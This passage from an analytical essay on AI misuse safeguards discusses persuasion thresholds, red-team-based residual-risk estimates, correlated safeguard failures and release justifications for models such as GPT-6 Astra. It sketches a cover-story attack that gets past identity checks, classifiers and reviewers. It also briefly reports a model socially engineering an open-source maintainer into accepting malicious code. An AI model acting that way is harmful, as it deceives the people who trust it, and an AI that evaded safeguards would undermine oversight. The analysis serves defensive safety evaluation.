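Trusted access fails for a similar reason. The owner of a network can authorise a test of it, but nobody can consent on the public's behalf to a campaign to change its mind. Charities, advertisers, churches and political parties are all legitimate persuaders, and any of them can mislead. A developer could confirm that a party is registered, but that wouldn't show that its leaflets will be honest. If the developer gave access to only some parties, it would be helping them win. A ban on campaigning would avoid favouritism among the parties that obey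 it, but it would also block legitimate uses.

Monitoring works better, at least against covert campaigns like those Anthropic has removed. But the harm from a single conversation happens in someone's mind, and the developer's records contain only the words. Users can't reliably report that harm either. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

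Monitoring rarely shows whether an influence campaign changed anyone's mind, even when it exposes the campaign. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) makes this point about recent reports of AI-assisted recruitment by extremists and of influence operations in many languages. A developer can count the posts it stopped, but it usually can't estimate how much harm that prevented.

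### One framework dropped it and another added it

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. The April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three and omits persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, to be tracked, a capability must now pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion has obvious trouble meeting the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. It also has trouble meeting the measurability criterion if we need to measure harm instead of opinion scores.

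OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would still address persuasion, through its Model Spec (its written rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures may be sensible, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards.

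Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, called the removal the big change its author was "definitely not okay with". The commentary also argued, about other risks that OpenAI had downgraded, that a developer can't limit its defenses to threats it can describe in detail. In July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks company policies, still listed the April 2025 framework among OpenAI's safety standards.

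Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold, for harmful manipulation in September 2025. When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative replied that it was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described tests of how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. The tests compare a model explicitly told to steer people with one that has no such instruction, and with a baseline that uses no AI.

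The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the level but marks it "exploratory" and describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent". A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google then requires a safety case before releasing the model outside the company. It argues against costlier security for the weights because this kind of harm develops slowly and society can defend itself.

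The framework suggests safeguards against misuse, including safety training, account moderation, fixing jailbreaks and checking users. Google could apply all of them to a highly manipulative model and still struggle to explain which requests the model should refuse or which users should have access.

### Too diffuse for a safety case, or a warning

One reading is that persuasion doesn't belong in a safety case. A safety case has to define "safe enough", which is easier when the harm is a single catastrophe. Harm from mass persuasion would more likely consist of many small shifts of opinion, mixed with the effects of news, advertising and friends. There is no agreement on how much of this harm would be unacceptable. On this reading, OpenAI was right to use ordinary rules of conduct, and a numerical threshold would only give a false impression of precision.

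The opposing reading is about the burden of proof, and holds that difficulty in measuring harm is a poor reason to assume there is little of it. If a model beat the best human hackers and its developer had no workable safeguard, few people would accept that the harm was too hard to define. Models are already more persuasive than the human experts they have faced in text conversations, and the available safeguards are weak.

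The evidence favours the first reading for mass political persuasion today. Effects fade, covert persuasion barely worked, and nobody has found a large effect outside experiments. But this reassurance depends on how people currently use chatbots, not on any safeguard. It could weaken if people came to rely on one chatbot for most of their advice, or if companies built products that kept users in long persuasive conversations.

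The first reading is much less convincing when the target is one person with something valuable to give away. The UK AI Security Institute describes an incident in summer 2026 in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Here, as in fraud, the victim, the harm and the moment of success are all identifiable, so a developer could test for this and write a safety case.

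For mass persuasion, developers could at least check whether the reassuring facts still hold. They could repeat Velez and colleagues' experiment with volunteers after major releases, on more topics and for longer than eight weeks, with the chatbot pushing everyone in the same direction.

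## Combining the safeguards into one estimate of risk

Developers usually rely on several safeguards. A malicious user may have to get past an identity check, the model's refusals, a classifier and later monitoring, each of which misses some misuse. A safety case has to show how much harm still occurs with all of them in place, and testing each safeguard separately doesn't measure this.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way to estimate harm from safeguard tests. Its hypothetical developer has a model that is too capable for an inability argument, so the developer claims instead that the safeguards keep the model's expected harm below some threshold, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year.

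### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

The attacker in this safety case is a novice with less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks identities, bans accounts, and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

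The developer then measures how much work it takes to get past all this:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of a real project.
2. A red team, people paid to evade the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer).
3. For each member of the team, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.
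4. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost. Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test, so they keep their accounts, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check.
5. The developer combines the curves into one and extends it beyond the range of the test.

The result is *E*(*r*), the time an attacker must spend on evasion to get *r* requests answered.

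### Turning effort into risk

The next step is an "uplift model", which treats time as the price an attacker pays. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds. Experts estimate this curve for a world without the AI model and, using capability tests, for a world with an unguarded one. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with the unguarded model. With safeguards, the attacker needs *E*(*r*) more days to get equally far:

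*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

Experts also estimate *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers persist, along with the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the average damage from a success, *D*. The expected yearly harm is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who persist for different lengths of time. The uplift is *R* with the guarded model minus *R* with no model.

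As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has no chance of success until the model has answered 100 of the attacker's requests, and a 10 per cent chance from then on. At five requests a day, getting 100 answers from an unguarded model takes 20 days. The safeguards add 40 days. Without any model, the attacker would need 100 days to get equally far.

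| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 20 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Guarded model | 60 | 5% | 0.05 |
| No model | 100 | 2% | 0.02 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.28 successes a year to 0.03. They reduce the number of people who persist long enough to have a chance, but not the number who start an attempt.

### Keeping the estimate current

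The developer releases the model only if the estimate is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, searching social media and the black market for jailbreaks as a real attacker would, and the developer updates the uplift model with the results. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had to do the rest of their projects. But the month is an arbitrary placeholder and the three months depend on made-up inputs, so we can't use either to estimate how much time a real developer would have.

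### Whether the premises hold

The estimate is cautious only if the red team is at least as good at evasion as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people for their skill, pay them for successes, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The team could also attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers. These advantages probably make the team better than a typical novice. But real attackers can use stolen accounts, as the hackers who took keys from Anthropic's customers did. A red team can't legally do this, so experts have to guess how much difference it would make. The safety case also needs separate evidence that the model gives no dangerous help to experts or governments, since the test covers only novices.

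The premise that effort deters attackers is less well supported. The estimate of how long they persist comes from surveying experts, and very few people have ever attempted this kind of attack. An attacker can skip most of the delay by buying a working jailbreak. A criminal gang expecting a large ransom may be willing to spend 40 extra days. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although more people might try if an AI system can help them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids that assumption by estimating uplift in the number of attacks, the choice of targets, and how well attacks work.

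Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can err on the side of caution. The curves for success are especially hard to estimate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure uplift in experiments with people. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one such experiment, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. The ratio, 2.53, was just below the 2.8 at which Anthropic would have required stronger safeguards. Yet every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such results how much the model would help with a real project lasting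 months.

A month's response time may be adequate for a weapons project that takes most of a year, but it is useless against data theft that takes three hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms to future work, so for code this safety case covers only slow, elaborate attacks.

The argument also depends on the safeguards staying on. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by saying that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both able and willing to remove them. But the developer itself can fail to run them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months, until April 2026. A red team testing the public service would not have found this.

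### Safeguards that fail together

A quicker way to combine safeguards is to multiply together the shares of attacks that each one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. It also observes that everyone recommends layering safeguards but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

Suppose a classifier misses 2 per cent of malicious attempts and monitoring misses 20 per cent. If the two fail independently, 0.4 per cent of attempts succeed. But the attempts that pass the classifier may be the well-disguised ones, which are also harder for monitoring to spot. If 90 per cent of those escape monitoring, 1.8 per cent of attempts succeed. Separate tests of each safeguard would give the same results in both cases, yet the risk is four and a half times as high in the second.

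Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same input:

share that succeeds = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares that each safeguard misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. In the example above, *ρ* is 0.25, which is close to the maximum of about 0.29 for these miss rates. The maximum is far below 1 because one safeguard misses much more than the other. A correlation of 0.25 therefore means that when the classifier fails, the other safeguard nearly always fails too.

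Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models. They measured each safeguard separately and combined the results into an estimate of the risk. In every comparison precise enough to tell, that estimate was lower than the attack success rate they measured against all seven together. They couldn't show that any pair shared a particular weakness, and much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered. The models were small and old, so the error may be a different size for leading models. But a developer that multiplies miss rates has no grounds for assuming its own error is small.

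Engineers encountered correlated failures long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the hard parts. The paper also describes a recent study of code written by twelve AI models. When five of the models voted on each answer, reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Shared errors are a concern for any developer whose classifier, monitoring system and automated investigator are all language models, particularly if it trained them on similar data.

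### One cover story for every check

Dual-use requests make a classifier and an investigator more likely to fail together. Some jailbreaks hide a request in a strange code or send it in hundreds of slight variations. These may confuse a classifier, but they look suspicious to an investigator, so the two safeguards complement each other. A request with a believable legitimate purpose lacks these signs of an attack, so the investigator may miss it too.

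A criminal could set up a small security firm, build a record of genuine work, and get verified. The criminal could then request a working exploit against a hospital's server and attach a forged contract in which the hospital orders a test. The identity check passes because the firm is real. The classifier allows the request because verified testers routinely write exploits. A reviewer who later reads the conversation sees a security firm doing its usual work, with a contract on file. All three safeguards rely on the false claim that the hospital agreed to the test, and none of them includes checking with the hospital.

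A false claim to be doing vaccine research could work the same way in biology, except for the few requests that hardly any honest customer makes. The multiplication is therefore least reliable where the hazardous capability is also the product.

Trusted access makes the safeguards even more dependent on each other, because passing the identity check turns off the classifier. Anthropic's February report mentions a life sciences company that could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the biology classifiers. The classifier's miss rate is 100 per cent for an attacker using an exempt account.

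Layers are still worth having, because a second safeguard helps whenever it stops anything the first misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that several imperfect protections are better than a search for a single perfect one. A second safeguard will usually help more if it uses different evidence from the first. Phoning the hospital would have exposed the forged contract, but another classifier reading the same conversation probably wouldn't have. To find out how much a layer adds, a developer can give testers a plausible company and a false story, and let them try to deceive the whole system from application to final review. Clymer and colleagues' method partly does this, since the red team faces refusals and classifiers together. But it measures bans and identity checks separately, so it would miss a cover story that defeats those as well.

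### What industry and government have published

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate residual risk. The forum gives no estimates of its own, but it describes an approach much like Clymer and colleagues', in which the developer also varies the inputs to see which affect the estimate most. It also describes testing safeguards separately to find the weak component, and together to find failures that separate tests miss.

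The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wants these estimates because, according to its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a developer that knew what measured safeguard performance corresponded to a given level of risk could set a pass mark in advance and make its release decisions transparent. The institute, which contributed to Clymer and colleagues' paper, presents the method as one possible approach and leaves others to set the pass mark.

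OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), require a "Safeguards Report" that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, describes how well they work, and assesses the residual risk. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it published the model's refusal rate on jailbreak tests but no estimate of that risk.

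Anthropic's February report, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, contains more of the figures an estimate needs. It repeats an earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its biology safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the gaps between jailbreaks would slow an attacker down. If jailbreaks appeared at regular intervals, someone who needed help on 30 separate days would have to wait roughly 150 to 300 days. An attacker who could get a full plan in one session would hardly be delayed, and Anthropic says it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

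Experience since then was mixed. Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months or more, even though it paid up to $45,000 for a new one and averaged over 100 active bounty hunters a month. But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks testers reported privately, and it did not publish how long. It had also made searching past conversations for misuse a lower priority, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. That removed some of the protection behind the classifiers. Anthropic moved back towards such searches in June, when it began storing conversations with its strongest models.

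The report also lists seven other ways an attacker might get sustained help, including buying a secret jailbreak, abusing an exemption and stealing the model's weights. It withholds one of the seven for public safety and describes most of them as unlikely, without giving probabilities. It concludes that the contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible". It does not combine the likelihoods of these routes, so a reader can't tell whether the chance that at least one would work is also low.

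### Whether a number is better than a word

The objection to going further and publishing a number is that nobody can check it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 1 in 100 per year and another at 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent if the first is right and 99.9 per cent if the second is, so such a decade would barely help us choose between estimates that differ a hundredfold. Multiplying several such guesses gives a result that looks like a measurement, and a company that wants to release its model can get an acceptable answer by adjusting any of them. Clymer and colleagues warn that choosing cautious values throughout could lead to "crying wolf" and burden developers for no good reason.

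In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic defines that risk as the sum of expected harms. Thezvi accepts this as a matter of accounting but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum or use it.

Rating the risk in words instead of numbers doesn't solve this problem. In August, Anthropic changed its rating of its February risk from "very low" to "low", and thezvi points out that the terms have no strict definition. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Someone who calls a risk "low" has still guessed how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed, but hasn't stated those guesses.

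Critics can at least challenge specific parts of an explicit argument. Another section of the February report argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A critic of a numerical misuse estimate could be even more specific, for example by showing that the risk rises from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent if failures have a correlation of 0.25 instead of being independent.

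In the uplift model, we can estimate the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove without the two most speculative inputs, the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Both multiply every term, so they cancel out. In the invented example, that share is about 89 per cent. A developer could publish this figure as a range, with the red-team results and persistence estimates behind it, but would still need the speculative inputs to decide whether the other 11 per cent is tolerable.

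## How developers justify the risk that remains

After applying its safeguards and estimating what they miss, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI faced that decision with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, just after placing the model at its policy's highest danger level.

### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical" in cybersecurity:

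- It can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened (specially defended) critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out an entire attack of a new kind on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

To test the first condition, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

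The security company Irregular ran its own tests, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios, which are closer to the second condition. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class.

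This is weak evidence for "many" hardened systems if the word is read strictly. OpenAI still made the cautious choice by declaring the threshold crossed, because doing so obliged it to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that waited for proof on many systems might be selling the capability in the meantime.

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes only a High standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had already reached Critical. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. On 18 August it said it would revise the framework, and its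 largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later. OpenAI had therefore been working out what Critical safeguards should be while building them for a model it was about to sell.

### What "sufficiently" is measured against

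OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition gives the size of the harm but no probability, while the example objective from Buhl and colleagues included both.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from comparable models that other companies have released. The standard for sufficient safeguards therefore depends partly on competitors. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group can consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The public gets only a summary of the internal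 report on the safeguards, because the full version contains details that would help attackers.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard for misuse "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI may not have written the Critical standard by then.

Outsiders have some legal means of holding a developer to its own policy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and so possibly the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI, which could face millions of dollars in penalties for a violation, disputes this. A violation is much easier to prove when a company skipped a step it promised to take than when it promised "sufficient" safeguards without specifying what would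 count as sufficient.

### Below an acceptable level

OpenAI's case for Astra is that safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. That argument has three premises:

1. The developer has set an acceptable level of risk before seeing the results.
2. With the safeguards in place, the risk is below that level.
3. The risk will stay below it for as long as people use the model.

OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about the second premise. Four private red-teaming companies could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. This evidence shows that OpenAI looked hard for weaknesses, but it doesn't establish how much risk remains or how much would have been unacceptable.

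If a developer doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable, its claim to be below that level can't be proven wrong. Developers can reply that any number would be a guess, because there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to estimate from, and that capability thresholds are a workable substitute. But a developer can use a threshold only to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, not to judge whether they are strong enough.

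OpenAI could improve its justification without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Its framework already requires it to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, in effect a pass mark. If it published these thresholds before testing, outsiders could at least see whether the safeguards met them.

### Others already supply it

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists, including the risk from competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". A developer can turn this around to defend a release:

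1. Attackers can already get the same capability from another model or tool.
2. They would use that source if this model were unavailable.
3. The release therefore adds little harm.

The first premise is most plausible for a company that is catching up, and weakest for the company that reaches a capability first. Open-weight models make it easier to defend, since attackers can run them without safeguards. The second premise needs evidence about what attackers actually do. A rival's model may be just as capable but slower, more expensive, or harder to use without getting caught.

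Even if both premises are true for every developer, the total risk can be high. Suppose *n* companies each sell an equally capable model, and in any month a ransomware gang has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each company's safeguards. The gang needs only one model, so if the safeguards fail independently, its chance of getting help that month is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Companies selling the capability | Gang's chance of getting help | Added by the last company |
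|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |

With ten companies, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the gang's chance by only about 4 percentage points, yet together they have raised it from zero to 65 per cent. If one jailbreak works on several models, the total is lower, but each company's contribution looks even smaller. In the extreme case, two companies sell the same capability with no safeguards. Withdrawing one model would then not reduce the risk at all, although the gang would get no help if both were withdrawn.

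The baseline can also rise over time. If each release may add 10 per cent to the risk that existed just before it, ten releases can multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without any company breaking the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses one for its High threshold in biology, where it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, but not when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

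The best defence of marginal reasoning is that a company controls only its own releases. If nine rivals will release their products anyway, the tenth company can prevent only its own 4 points of risk by withholding its product, and its honest customers lose that product. This is a good argument about what one company should do alone, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. It also gives all ten companies a reason to support a rule that binds everyone.

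### What the frameworks allow when rivals are careless

OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stricter.

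Two companies that both followed this clause couldn't lower each other's standards, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. A careless third company could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. The requirement not to "meaningfully" increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but a series of small increases could each satisfy it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in accounting for competitors. It separates what the company will do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In biology, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to following all its recommendations alone.

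If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

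These rules at least make it harder to present a small marginal risk as a small absolute risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk others already pose. But the policy has no capability threshold for hacking, the dual-use skill that Anthropic sells most openly. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 revision removed, without explanation, the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect such risks to reach catastrophic scale.

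Google DeepMind took a similar position on competitors in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

### The benefits are larger

Anthropic's policy requires it to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. OpenAI appealed to such benefits in August, when it wrote that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. A developer who defends a release this way has to show that the release brings benefits people would otherwise go without, that these benefits exceed the expected harm, and that a safer form of release would lose too many of them.

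Developers can't easily argue both that a release adds little marginal risk and that it greatly benefits defenders. If attackers can already get the capability elsewhere, defenders usually can too, so the release adds little benefit as well as little harm. If the new model is much better than its rivals, both may be large. A developer that counts only the marginal risk but the full benefit is using two different baselines.

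A release could help defenders much more than attackers if the two groups have different alternatives. For example, a criminal can use a jailbroken open-weight model, while a hospital needs a supported product that its lawyers will approve. A developer making this argument would have to show that it holds for its own customers.

The argument about defenders also supports a narrower release better than a general one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, the tier for verified defenders. Most of the benefit to defenders therefore comes from trusted access. OpenAI has to justify selling Astra to everyone else by the work they use it for, such as writing software or analysing data, and most of those customers don't need it to be good at hacking.

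A harder objection is that the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt. A software company might find flaws in its code faster while patients suffer because criminals have shut down a hospital's computers. Adding up benefits and harms can hide this. Developers can fairly reply that a patched flaw protects everyone who uses the software, including people who have never heard of the model. That reply works for hacking if patches arrive in time. It is less convincing for a pandemic, because no number of useful experiments would undo one.

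Anthropic's policy also lists the company's ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the reasons for continuing to advance its models. This may be a fair point, because a careful company with the best model probably has more influence than one without. But any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could use the same argument to defend almost any release. Outsiders should therefore give this reason little weight without evidence of what the company's influence has achieved.

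### Start small and widen

The remaining justification is that a developer can release a capability to a few people, watch what happens, and correct its mistakes before offering it more widely. OpenAI did this with Astra's advanced hacking skills, which it gave first to a small group of testers and then to organisations in Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed the same pattern. The argument needs four premises:

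1. The first users are few and trustworthy enough to limit the harm.
2. Problems will show up while the group is still small.
3. The developer will slow down or reverse course if they do.
4. What happens with the first users is a good guide to what will happen with later ones.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A developer picks its first users because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how others will behave. Even if later users were just like them, and none of 200 approved organisations misused the model in a trial, the true rate of misuse could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent. That would mean 1,500 cases among 100,000 customers.

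A small release reveals problems that don't depend on bad intent much better than those that do. If an agent exceeds its instructions, or a filter blocks ordinary security work, trusted users will notice and report it. Delaying wider release also gives defenders time to fix flaws before more people can find them. These are good reasons to begin with a small group, but they don't show that it will be safe to give the next group access.

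The third premise depends partly on money, because withdrawing a model after thousands of companies have built products on it costs far more than withholding it would have. A developer can make its promise to reverse course more credible by announcing in advance what would lead it to stop, such as a certain number of stolen accounts. Without such an announcement, pressure from customers is likely to push towards wider access.

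This argument also covered only part of the Astra release. Other customers got the model with its full safeguards in September, and for them OpenAI relied on the claim that those safeguards were sufficient.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Older industries have faced decisions like this for decades. British safety law expects an employer to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 uses similar words, but their meaning comes largely from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

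In practice, the approach has three parts:

- **An upper limit.** The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, generally treats a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits.
- **A duty to reduce.** Being under the limit is not enough. The employer must keep looking for reasonable improvements, although the regulator seldom asks for more once the yearly chance is below about 1 in a million.
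- **A cost test.** The employer may reject an improvement only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose a chemical company could spend £500,000 on an extra shut-off valve that would prevent 0.1 expected deaths over its plant's life. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the company may well have to install it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate. If the case went to court, the company would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

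OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks set no numerical limit on risk above which benefits no longer count. Both companies say they expect to keep improving their safeguards, and Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals but calls them "not hard commitments". Neither has specified how much money it would spend or how much delay it would accept to remove a given amount of risk. Anthropic comes closest by promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable. That ties its effort to what competitors do, whereas a British factory can't justify an unguarded machine by showing that another factory has one.

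Under a cost test, a developer that chose not to monitor its models as closely as OpenAI does internally would have to show that the extra computing cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm that closer monitoring could prevent, instead of just deciding that its other safeguards were sufficient.

Risk is harder to calculate for AI than for factories, because AI developers have very few accident statistics. But British inspectors often don't require a calculation. They ask whether the employer has followed established good practice, and expect a reason if it hasn't. This test would be easier than a calculation to apply to AI, though developers are still working out what good practice is. Even now, it would be hard to find a good reason for Anthropic's failure to run its biology classifiers on contractors' conversations.

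### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to have criteria for accepting risk. Signing is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, or explain why other criteria are more suitable. It must justify how it uses these criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take steps such as adding safeguards, or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again. METR (2025) published a template for such policies, based mainly on the Code, in which deciding whether to accept a risk is a separate step from identifying and analysing it.

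OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to the Code and California's law. The framework has three tiers for hacking, and the highest uses the same two conditions as the Critical threshold. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. It also promises to record why it thinks the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

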